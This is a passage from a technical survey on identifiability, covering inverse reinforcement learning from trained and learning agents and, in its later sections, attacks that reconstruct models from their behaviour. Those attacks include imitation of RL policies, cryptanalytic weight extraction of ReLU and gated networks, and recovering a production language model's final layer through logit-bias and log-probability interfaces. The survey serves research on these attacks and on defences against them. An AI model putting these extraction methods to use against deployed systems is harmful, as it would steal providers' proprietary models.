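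If training has reached an optimum at finite parameters, the gradient is zero there, so the reward weights $\omega$ satisfy $J_\theta\,\omega = 0$. The solutions form a space of dimension $q$ minus the rank of $J_\theta$. If the rank is $q-1$, the weights are unique up to a factor. With a lower rank, several different rewards fit equally well. The rank can't exceed the number of policy parameters $d$, so the method can identify the weights of at most $d+1$ reward features, up to that factor.

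The factor could be negative, which would turn a maximum into a minimum. Pirotta and Restelli therefore require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one.

Suppose an agent on the two-state machine has to switch with the same probability $p$ in both states. It earns $\omega_1$ for each step in state 2 and pays $\omega_2$ for each switch. Its expected reward and the derivative are

$$\omega_1\,\frac{p}{1+2p} - \omega_2\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\omega_1}{(1+2p)^2} - \omega_2.$$

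At $p = 0.5$, the derivative is zero only if $\omega_1 = 4\omega_2$. An observer who sees this agent switch half the time can conclude that the reward for a step in state 2 is four times the penalty for a switch.

If we add a third feature, a bonus for switching in state 2, the Jacobian still has only one row, so the null space has two dimensions. It contains the weights $(4,1,0)$ but also $(0,3,8)$. Under $(0,3,8)$, $p = 0.5$ is the agent's worst choice, with an expected reward of −0.5, compared with 0 for never switching and −0.33 for always switching. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) therefore uses second derivatives to choose a reward within the null space.

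The method works only if something limits the agent's policies. Suppose the agent could choose $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately and still had $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$. The occupancy Jacobian then has its maximum rank, so the only rewards with zero gradient are those whose expected value is the same under every policy. With the same freedom, an agent with any other reward would move towards a deterministic policy, where the gradient approaches zero for every reward.

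Pirotta and Restelli recommend first removing linearly dependent reward features, which they do by removing columns of the Jacobian. Taken literally, this would also prevent recovery of the true weights, because at an optimum the columns, weighted by the true weights, sum to zero and are therefore linearly dependent. It is safer to check for linear dependence among the features themselves.

They also bound the effect of errors in the gradients. If the observer estimates each column with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the distance between the true and recovered weights is at most

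$$\sqrt{2\Bigl(1-\sqrt{1-(\varepsilon/\rho)^2}\Bigr)},$$

where $\rho$ is the radius of the largest $(q-1)$-dimensional ball that fits inside the convex hull of the estimated gradients. For small errors this is roughly $\varepsilon/\rho$. If the gradients nearly line up, $\rho$ is small and even accurate estimates may be useless.

Their experiments used linear-quadratic regulators, which are control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. When the policy parameters were known, the method recovered the weights well from few runs in problems with up to 20 dimensions. The choice of gradient estimator could matter more than the amount of data. In two dimensions, a basic estimator using 1,000 runs had a larger error than a version with a noise-reducing baseline using 10.

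### Watching an agent learn

An agent that is still learning reveals more, because each update shows which way the gradient points. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the agent follows the policy gradient with learning rate $\alpha_t$, so that its steps are $\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t = \alpha_t J_t\,\omega$. The observer chooses the weights that minimise $\sum_t \lVert \Delta_t - \alpha_t J_t\,\omega\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

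$$\hat\omega = \Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t^2 J_t^{\mathsf T}J_t\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_t \alpha_t J_t^{\mathsf T}\Delta_t.$$

The inverse exists if and only if no nonzero $\omega$ satisfies $J_t\,\omega = 0$ at every step, which means that the Jacobians stacked on top of each other have rank $q$. (The published lemma requires the sum of the matrices $\alpha_t J_t$ to have full rank. This is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because Jacobians from different steps can cancel in the sum.)

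Take the flexible agent with policy features $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which starts at $\theta = (0,0)$. For the same two reward features, time in state 2 and the cost of switching, the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0625 & -0.25 \\ -0.03125 & -0.0625 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$J$ has rank 2, so no reward of this form makes the agent optimal, but the observer can recover the weights from one step. If the weights are $(4,1)$ and the learning rate is 1, the agent moves to $(0,-0.1875)$. Solving $J\omega = (0,-0.1875)$ returns $(4,1)$, including the scale and the sign. The agent with a single switching probability has only one row per step, so the observer would need two steps at different values of $p$.

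If the learning rate is unknown but constant, the observer can recover the weights only up to a positive factor. If it changes from step to step, each step adds an unknown. For the agent with one parameter, the observer then learns only the gradient's sign from each step. Ramponi and colleagues alternate between estimating the learning rates and the weights until both converge.

They prove that with known policy parameters and learning rates, $m$ observed steps and $n$ runs for estimating the Jacobians, the error is with high probability at most of order

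$$\frac{M}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{dq\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(dq)}{m}}+\sqrt{dq}\right).$$

Here $M$ bounds the Jacobians, $\lambda$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $\hat J^{\mathsf T}\hat J$ for the stacked estimates $\hat J$, and $\delta$ is part of the failure probability. The last term doesn't shrink as $m$ grows, because noise in the Jacobian biases a least-squares fit however many steps the observer records. Only more runs per step reduce this bias.

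### Experiments with observed learners

Ramponi and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with five areas, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters, it recovered the weights from a single learning step if there were enough runs to estimate the gradient. With only five runs per step, observing up to ten steps compensated for the noise, and the bias in the bound had no visible effect.

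However, if the five areas cover the whole grid, as the description suggests, their features always sum to one. Adding a constant to all five weights then leaves the gradient unchanged, so the true Jacobian has a rank of at most four. Noise in the estimated Jacobian would hide this rank deficiency. The comparison might not reveal it either, because subtracting the mean from these weights changes the normalised weight vector by only about 0.1.

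In a second test, the observer had to estimate the policies from behaviour. The method recovered the weights for four kinds of learner, including Q-learning, which does not follow a policy gradient. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, which assumes the agent improves steadily under an entropy bonus, failed for the policy-gradient learner. On two simulated robots, new agents trained on the recovered reward performed well under the original reward, although one learned more slowly. This shows that the recovered rewards were useful, but the weights could still have been wrong.

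A preliminary driving experiment compared weights. The agent followed rules with adjustable parameters, and the observer approximated its behavior with a linear policy.

| | Time | Jerk | Harsh slowing | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.9980 |
| Recovered weights | 0.0401 | 0.0174 | 0.0000 | 0.9424 |

The recovered weights have the correct order of importance, but they make a crash only 24 times as important as time, compared with about 590 times under the true weights. Ramponi and colleagues call the two sets quite similar, but because of this difference, an agent trained on the recovered reward might accept risks that the original would avoid.

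### How errors in the parameters carry over

The observer usually has to estimate both $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, and errors in both end up in the step between them. For a linear Gaussian policy and one step with a learning rate of 1, Ramponi and colleagues bound the error in the reward weights by a term proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}(J)}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n\,\eta}}.$$

$\eta$ measures how well the policy features of visited states span the parameter space, and $\sigma_{\min}(J)$ is the smallest singular value of the policy-gradient Jacobian. The errors from a hard-to-identify policy and a hard-to-identify reward therefore multiply.

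In the two-state example with 10,000 recorded pairs from each policy, the standard errors of the reward weights are about 1.5 and 0.3, for true values of 4 and 1, even if the observer knows the Jacobian exactly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is ten times smaller but the errors in the parameters stay the same, so the errors in the weights are ten times larger. The observer needs a hundred times as much data to compensate. Comparing policies many updates apart would help, but the gradient changes from one update to the next.

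### Policies whose parameters are not identifiable

Ramponi and colleagues assume that the policy parameters are identifiable to make their estimates consistent, but this assumption is unnecessary for log-linear policies. Suppose the observer's estimate of each $\theta_t$ is off by some vector $v_t$ that doesn't affect behaviour. The Jacobian is still correct because it depends only on the policy. The estimated step is off by $v_{t+1}-v_t$, but this error is orthogonal to every column of $J_t$, because moving the parameters in a direction that doesn't affect behaviour leaves every expected reward unchanged. Multiplying by $J_t^{\mathsf T}$ therefore removes the error, and the recovered reward is the same.

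In a neural network, swapping two neurons reorders the rows of the Jacobian, and rescaling a neuron multiplies some rows by constants. Neither changes the null space, so an observer of a fully trained agent can use any such version of the network. For a learning agent, the observer must keep the neurons in the same order from one fit to the next, or the differences between fits are meaningless. Scale also matters because if the observer's copy of a neuron has incoming weights twice as large as the original's, the steps in those weights are twice as large and the gradients half as large, which would imply rewards four times too large.

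The parametrisation also matters if no reward in the class makes the gradient exactly zero. Pirotta and Restelli's method then returns the weights with the shortest gradient, and length depends on the coordinates. The earlier agent that has to use a single switching probability and chooses $p = 0.5$ has true weights in a ratio of 4 to 1. An observer who wrongly assumes that it could have chosen $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately gets a ratio of 4.3 to 1 with the policy features $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but 2.2 to 1 with a separate score for each state, even though both parametrisations describe the same policies. Measuring length with the inverse Fisher matrix would give 2.5 to 1 in both cases. This makes the answer consistent, but it doesn't correct the wrong assumption about what the agent could do.

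### Entropy-regularised agents

Developers often add a bonus for randomness, equal to $\lambda$ times the entropy of the action probabilities. The best policy is then a softmax with finite scores, so even a fully flexible agent keeps revealing how strongly it prefers one action to another. But this still doesn't determine the reward. Let $V(s)$ be the best achievable discounted total of rewards and bonuses from state $s$. The optimal policy satisfies

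$$\lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s),$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

An observer who knows the policy, $\lambda$, the discount factor and the transition probabilities still doesn't know $V$. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that every choice of $V$ gives a reward for which the policy is optimal. The rewards for which a known policy is optimal therefore form an $|S|$-dimensional family. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work in economics.

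The terms with $V$ are combinations of the flow equations' weights, so they have the same expected value under every policy. Watching an agent learn therefore wouldn't reveal them either.

The table shows two rewards for the two-state machine. With $\lambda = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.5, both lead to $p_1 = 0.62$ and $p_2 = 0.38$.

| Reward | (1, stay) | (1, switch) | (2, stay) | (2, switch) |
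|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 for being in state 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 0.5 for choosing state 2 next | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row is the zero-gradient reward from the section on the Jacobian.

The ambiguity doesn't matter for some purposes. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that $\log\pi$ can serve as the reward when comparing policies in the same environment, because all rewards in the family agree on the differences between policies. To obtain a single reward, they add a normalisation, such as a reward of zero for a reference action, and then construct confidence intervals whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects one reward by least squares and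 tracks how errors in the estimated policy affect it. Such conventions make the estimate well defined but don't show which reward the developers used. For instance, setting the reward for staying to zero on the two-state machine would select a reward of 1 for switching in state 1 and −1 for switching in state 2, which is neither A nor B.

If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state, A is the only possibility up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for this assumption to determine the reward up to a constant in general. The assumption is also partly testable. On the two-state machine, a reward that depends only on the state implies $p_1 + p_2 = 1$, so no such reward could explain an agent with $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.6$.

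Another option is to assume a reward that is linear in known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study this case for fixed-length runs in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two weight vectors lead to the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in the null space of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of their loss function. This null space is the same for all weights, much like the invisible directions of a log-linear policy. If it contains only zero, the squared error of the estimated weights falls like $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs. In deterministic environments, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors if the assumed reward class is correct. However, the bound weights errors by the Hessian, so it allows large errors in directions that barely affect behaviour.

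All these results depend on how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore analyses the ambiguity separately for optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational agents, and examines how wrong the assumed model can be before it leads to false conclusions. For example, if the agent with $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$ has to use the same switching probability in both states and has no entropy bonus, time in state 2 is worth four times the penalty for a switch. If it can set the two probabilities separately and has an entropy bonus, no positive multiple of that reward fits its behaviour, and it may have no preferences at all.

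### A second discount factor or environment

The ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to. A second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor weighs the two differently. With a discount factor of 0.9, reward A gives $p_1 = 0.71$ on the two-state machine, while reward B still gives 0.62, so the two rewards can be distinguished.

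In general, let the two agents have discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and transition probabilities $P$ and $\tilde P$. A reward can remain ambiguous only if there are functions $w$ and $\tilde w$, neither of them constant, such that

$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

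Cao and colleagues prove that if no such functions exist, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. This condition is again a rank condition, on $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in a form that is easier to check and also considers three environments.

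The condition fails if actions don't affect transitions, as with the program that recommends films. The equations for different actions are then identical, so a second discount factor adds no information. Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations may be badly conditioned. If the second discount factor were 0.51 instead of 0.9, rewards A and B would predict values of $p_1$ that differ by only 0.002.

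The second policy must also be optimal for its own conditions, so moving a trained agent to a new environment doesn't help if its policy stays fixed. Developers could train another agent on the same reward, but an outsider usually can't. Games between several agents raise a similar problem. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that a fixed pair of policies can't reveal the exact reward if the corresponding linear system isn't invertible, and aims instead for a reward that preserves the players' strategic behaviour.

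### Rank limits in receding-horizon control

Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first action and then plan again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) examines when an observer can recover the costs that such a controller minimises. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the first action is $Mx+b$, where $x$ is the state. If the state has $n$ dimensions and the action has $m$, then $M$ and $b$ together contain $m(n+1)$ numbers. The observer can therefore recover at most $m(n+1)$ cost coefficients, however long they watch, and at most $Km$ from $K$ observations. If the state and action each have one dimension and three coefficients are unknown, the Jacobian of the observed actions with respect to the coefficients has rank at most 2, so the observer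 cannot recover all three.

Observing the controller in a new state helps only if that state lies outside the affine hull of the states already observed, which is the smallest flat space that contains them. For example, once the observer has seen the controller's actions in two states, a third state on the line through them adds no information, because the action there follows from the other two. Actions throughout the hull are determined in the same way, so all cost functions that fit the data predict the same actions there. Outside the hull, the prediction error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it.

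In their numerical experiment, an observer could predict the controller perfectly at its original planning horizon of 10 steps and still have the wrong costs. The unknown cost matrix had three coefficients, but at most two were recoverable because the state had two dimensions, the action had one, and the costs had no linear terms.

The missing coefficient affected predictions when the horizon changed. With noise-free data, the inferred costs predicted actions with a mean error of 0.16 at a horizon of 4 and 0.38 at a horizon of 2. Copying the original policy gave much larger errors, 0.70 and 1.86. Recordings at a second horizon would provide up to two more equations, which could be enough to determine the third coefficient, much as a second discount factor does for an entropy-regularised agent.

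## Attacks that reconstruct a model from its behaviour

Some attackers can only watch an agent act, while others can send the model any input and read its exact action probabilities. An attacker may want a working copy of the model (imitation), its weights (parameter extraction) or private facts about its training. Each combination of access and goal depends on a different identifiability condition.

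| Goal | What the attacker sees | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recorded states and actions | The record covers the states in which the copy will operate |
| Parameter extraction | Recorded states and actions | Action probabilities in visited states determine the parameters up to symmetry |
| Parameter extraction | Action probabilities for chosen inputs | Action probabilities on all permitted inputs determine the parameters up to symmetry |
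| Parameter extraction | Only the top action for chosen inputs | The boundaries between actions determine the parameters up to symmetry and the scale of the scores |
| Private facts | The trained policy | Different training conditions lead to different policies |

### Imitating an agent from recorded behaviour

Early attacks on reinforcement-learning agents were designed to imitate the agent's behaviour. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) attacked agents trained to balance a pole on a cart with three common algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO2). The attacker records up to 5,000 steps of states, actions and rewards, then trains a copy using this data and further practice in a replica of the environment. The attacker then finds small changes to the copy's input that alter its action, and applies the same changes to the original's input. The table shows the number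 of steps, out of 500 in a run, on which the original's action also changed.

| Target | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 | 78 | 175 |
| A2C | 22 | 151 | 156 |
| PPO2 | 75 | 113 | 174 |

These copies had not yet learned to balance the pole optimally, so even a mediocre imitation can help an attacker. In another experiment, Behzadan and Hsu used the copies to train an adversary that chooses when to tamper with the target's observations. Tampering with 6 to 11 steps per run lowered the target's score by about 480 to 490 points out of a possible 500, and the number of recorded observations made little difference. But they assumed that every manipulation produced the intended action.

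In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) gave their attacker less information. The attacker saw states and chosen actions, but not action probabilities, and did not know the network or the training algorithm. A classifier first inferred the family of training algorithms from sequences of actions. The attacker then trained a copy using an algorithm from that family and generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network imitates the target while another is trained to distinguish the imitation from the target. They reported copies that reached 100 per cent of the target's performance and 97 per cent fidelity to its behaviour.

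Neither attack recovers the target's parameters. Chen, Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude that goal, because different parameter values can give the same outputs and some neurons never contribute to the output. The amount of data also limits recovery. With two possible actions, 1,000 recorded actions contain at most 1,000 bits. The pole-balancing network from the section on neural networks has 337 visible dimensions, so that is about three bits per dimension, far too few to determine a weight precisely. The recorded actions can still be enough to learn a simple rule about when to push left or right.

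A successful imitation is therefore evidence that the copy matches the target in the recorded states. Chen, Guo and colleagues define a successful attack as one whose copy stays close to the target on every sequence of states. Recordings of normal operation can't show that the copy stays close in states they don't include.

### What chosen inputs add

An attacker who can query the model directly can ask about states the agent never visits. In the earlier example with three policy features, a single query about the third state would make the parameters identifiable. Each query adds rows to the Jacobian, so well-chosen queries can raise its rank to the network's functional dimension, but no further.

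Chosen inputs also allow an attacker to measure derivatives by placing queries close together. Take the earlier network with the score $f(x) = 3\,[x]_+ - 2\,[x-1]_+$. For a small step $h$, the second difference

$$\frac{f(x+h)+f(x-h)-2f(x)}{h}$$

is 3 at $x=0$, −2 at $x=1$, and zero wherever the score has no bend within a distance of $h$. It therefore reveals where each neuron switches on or off and by how much it changes the slope. It doesn't reveal the neuron's orientation, because $[x]_+$ and $[-x]_+$ have the same second difference at zero. Here the orientation follows from the score being zero for all negative $x$.

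With several inputs, the second difference at a bend is proportional to $|w\cdot\Delta|$, where $w$ contains the neuron's incoming weights and $\Delta$ is the direction of the step. Comparing different directions gives $w$ up to scale and sign. The scale doesn't matter, because a ReLU neuron's outgoing weights can compensate for it, but the sign does. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat the second layer as the first.

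### Extracting ReLU networks from their scores

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated extraction as a cryptanalysis problem, with the weights as the secret key. They extracted a 100,000-parameter network trained to recognise handwritten digits in under an hour, using $2^{21.5}$ queries (about 3 million, or 30 per parameter). The copy's output differed from the original's by at most $2^{-25}$ (about $3\times10^{-8}$) on any input. For a 4,000-parameter network, $2^{18.5}$ queries reduced the worst error to $2^{-40.4}$.

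The number of queries grew only polynomially with the size of the network, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons because the attack searched through combinations of signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced the computing time to polynomial. It applied its attack to an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million parameters, and the new techniques took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

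Sign recovery is still a weak point. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites Foerster and colleagues' finding that the faster method commonly gets some signs wrong, and that more samples don't reliably correct them. One wrong sign in an early layer can ruin the recovery of every later layer. For PReLU networks, which multiply negative inputs by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero, Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore developed a method that recovers the sign and the slope together. They also showed that the probabilities of the top few classes can replace the raw scores, and that the number of classes shown makes little difference. For a policy, publishing probabilities for only the most likely actions would therefore offer little protection.

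These attacks assumed that the attacker knew the number of layers and their widths. Two groups removed this assumption. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guessed the width of each layer and looked for traces of a wrong guess. If the guess is three neurons too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, removed it for convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights, a kernel, to every patch of an image. A recovered weight vector is zero outside the patch that its neuron takes as input, so the pattern of zeros reveals the size of the kernel and how far it moves between patches. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested.

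### When the attacker sees only the top action

Many interfaces return only the highest-scoring class, which for a policy is the action a greedy agent would take. An attacker can still find the boundary between two actions, where their scores are equal. In a ReLU network, this boundary is flat until it crosses a neuron's activation boundary, where it usually bends.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) states the precise rank condition through which these bends determine a neuron's weights. With $d$ inputs, the activation boundary of a first-layer neuron is a flat surface of $d-1$ dimensions, and each bend is a flat piece of that surface with $d-2$ dimensions. If $d$ is at least three, two bends that aren't parallel span all $d-1$ dimensions. The neuron's weight vector lies along the only direction perpendicular to both.

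*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) was the first to extract functionally equivalent ReLU networks from labels alone. It extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on a single processor core. Ito, Miura and Todo argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that this method needs exponential time and works only for some networks. Carlini and colleagues later claimed a polynomial-time attack. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made that attack's slowest step, sorting the bends by neuron, several orders of magnitude faster and extended the approach to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

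Ito and colleagues dispute the polynomial-time claim. The attack needs to observe each neuron switching on or off, and they found that some neurons in trained networks almost never do. The number of queries needed to see such a neuron switch grows exponentially with the network's depth. A single neuron that is always on can stop the attack, because its weights affect every later layer but it never produces a bend. Neurons that are always off can be ignored, since they don't affect the output.

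They recover the effect of these neurons from bends in the next layer. The recovered network matches the original as long as the neurons stay on, but its parameters may differ, as in Grillo and Montúfar's example of two neurons that are always on. For such networks, matching the behaviour may therefore be feasible in polynomial time even when recovering the exact parameters is not.

Labels also don't fully determine the output layer. Biswas and colleagues point out that multiplying all scores by the same positive number, or adding the same function of the input to all of them, never changes which score is highest. Adding the function doesn't change softmax probabilities either, but multiplying the scores generally does.

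### Matching predictions without matching parameters

Biswas and colleagues also tested how closely agreement in predictions tracks parameter recovery. They recovered as many weight directions as they could, estimated the biases, and trained the rest of the network on the target's labels. The table shows results for four networks. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero. The last column gives agreement on artificial inputs spread more widely than the data.

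| Target | Weight directions recovered | Agreement on test data | Agreement on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, ReLU | 139 of 256 | 100% | 43% |
| Synthetic data, leaky ReLU | 226 of 256 | 100% | 28% |
| Photographs, ReLU | 499 of 832 | 56% | 34% |
| Photographs, leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 58% | 34% |

The first copy agrees with its target on every test input, although the attack recovered only about half of the weight directions. The synthetic data consist of clusters that the target classifies perfectly, so any other accurate classifier agrees with it. A network trained only on the target's labels also reached 100 per cent agreement. In the last row, the attack recovered 97 per cent of the directions, but the copy made the same prediction as the target only 58 per cent of the time. To reproduce a network's behaviour, a copy also needs the right signs, lengths and biases.

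In another test, the sign search had no access to the target's weights, and only 46 per cent of the signs it decided were correct, slightly worse than guessing. After the remaining training, the copies still agreed with their targets on 99.7 per cent of test inputs on average.

The recovery figures overstate what a real attacker could do, because the experiments used the target's gradients, hidden activations and true weights at several stages. An interface that returns only labels would not provide these. In one comparison, removing one form of this access reduced the number of recovered directions from 142 to 24 out of 256.

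### Gated blocks and numerical precision

Many language models use gated feed-forward blocks instead of simple ReLU neurons. Each hidden unit passes one linear function of the input, the gate, through a smooth activation function and multiplies the result by a second linear function of the input. Smooth functions lack the sharp bends of a ReLU, so an attacker has to use curvature instead.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use a symmetry of the activation function to find the sign of each gate. For a unit with gate weights $g$, value weights $u$ and the common SiLU activation, let $f(x)$ be its output. Then

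$$\frac{f(x)+f(-x)}{2} = \frac{(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)}{2}, \qquad \frac{f(x)-f(-x)}{2} = \frac{(g\cdot x)\tanh(g\cdot x/2)\,(u\cdot x)}{2}.$$

Reversing the sign of $g$ reverses the sign of the first expression but leaves the second unchanged. The attacker can therefore estimate the size of the gate weights from the second expression and their sign from the first.

With high-precision arithmetic, Shi and Fu recovered blocks from six layers of a Qwen model with median errors between $3.9\times10^{-8}$ and $8.8\times10^{-6}$. They also recovered a full-sized block from a Gemma model and all 8,192 gate directions in a reduced version of a Llama block. When the blocks used the lower-precision formats common in practice, the median error rose to between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent, and no recovery reproduced every stored weight.

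This method needs direct access to a single block, so it is not an attack on a deployed language model. Calculating a block's responses from the model's final output remains unsolved.

Low precision can also make parameters impossible to recover exactly, because neighbouring weights may give the same result after rounding. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, measured this in simulated attacks that infer weights from a chip's power consumption. In 16-bit arithmetic, changing a weight to the next possible value left its product with the input unchanged for about a quarter of inputs. The attack needed only 5,000 measurements to match the accuracy of an eight-layer network, but it still got some of the network's weights wrong with 150,000 noise-free measurements.

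### The last layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of commercial language models through their public interfaces. This layer multiplies a hidden vector with $h$ entries by a matrix $W$ to produce a score for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. In a typical model, $h$ might be 4,096 and $l$ might be 32,000 or more.

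The attack rests on the difference between these two numbers. Suppose the attacker collects the full score vectors for $n$ prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then

$$Q = WH,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors for those prompts. $W$ has only $h$ columns, so the rank of $Q$ is at most $h$, however many prompts the attacker uses. If $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$, the rank of $Q$ is exactly $h$ and reveals the width of the model. In practice, rounding gives $Q$ full rank, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in its singular values. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the drop comes almost exactly at its true width of 2,048. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the attack found 757 rather than 768, because the hidden vectors effectively use only 757 dimensions.

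The columns of $Q$ also span the same space as the columns of $W$. This determines $W$ only up to multiplication by an invertible $h\times h$ matrix $G$, the same ambiguity as in any log-linear policy with unknown features. With $h = 4{,}096$ and $l = 32{,}000$, $W$ has 131 million entries and $G$ has 17 million, so the attack would determine 114 million dimensions, less than 2 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues show that one can in principle reduce the ambiguity to a rotation or reflection, which leaves about half as many unknowns, but they have no efficient algorithm for this.

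No commercial interface the attackers knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The attackers could measure all score differences by raising different tokens into the top five. Even without any probabilities, an attacker can measure how far a token's score is below the top score by finding the smallest bias that makes the token win. Being able to adjust scores therefore lets an attacker recover magnitudes that greedy choices alone would not show.

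Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the whole matrix, up to $G$, from OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but didn't publish those widths or extract the matrices.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One suggested measure was to stop users from combining biases with log-probabilities, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers, because the rank argument needs a linear map between the unknown vectors and the output. Shi and Fu recover isolated blocks, which are another component of the model, but their work doesn't solve this problem.

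Providers often round each stored weight to 4 or 8 bits, which might make it possible to determine $G$. Probably only one matrix of the form $WG$ has entries that all fit the rounded format, so restricting the parameters to that format could make the matrix identifiable. Finding the right $G$ is computationally hard in general, although particular cases might be easier.

### Inferring how an agent was trained

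A policy can also reveal facts about its training environment. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) tested two attacks that recover such facts. In the first, the attacker knows some constraints on the transition probabilities and uses a genetic algorithm to reconstruct the map of a grid world from a trained policy. In the second, the attacker infers which of several candidate environments the agent trained in. Both attacks were highly accurate.

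Such an attack works only if the candidate environments lead to different policies. Suppose an agent on the two-state machine gets a reward of 1 for each step in state 2, and during training the switch worked only with probability $q$. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy for every positive $q$ is to switch in state 1 and stay in state 2, so an attacker can't tell from the policy how reliable the switch was.

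With an entropy bonus of weight 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the optimal policy is

$$p_1 = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q}{1+q}\right), \qquad p_2 = 1-p_1.$$

A perfectly reliable switch gives $p_1 = 0.62$, and one that works half the time gives 0.58, so an attacker who knows the reward can calculate $q$. But a reliable switch with a reward of 2/3 also gives 0.58, so an attacker who knows neither the reward nor the environment can't tell these two cases apart. Conversely, methods for inferring the reward usually assume that the transition probabilities are known.

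The training algorithm is also private. To prepare their imitation attack, Chen, Guo and colleagues used a classifier to infer the algorithm's family from behaviour. This depends on the same condition, that different families of algorithms produce different patterns of behaviour.

### Which defences lower the rank

A defence that lowers the rank of what an attacker can observe makes some parameters impossible to recover, however much data the attacker collects. If it only makes the observations less accurate, the attacker needs more data.

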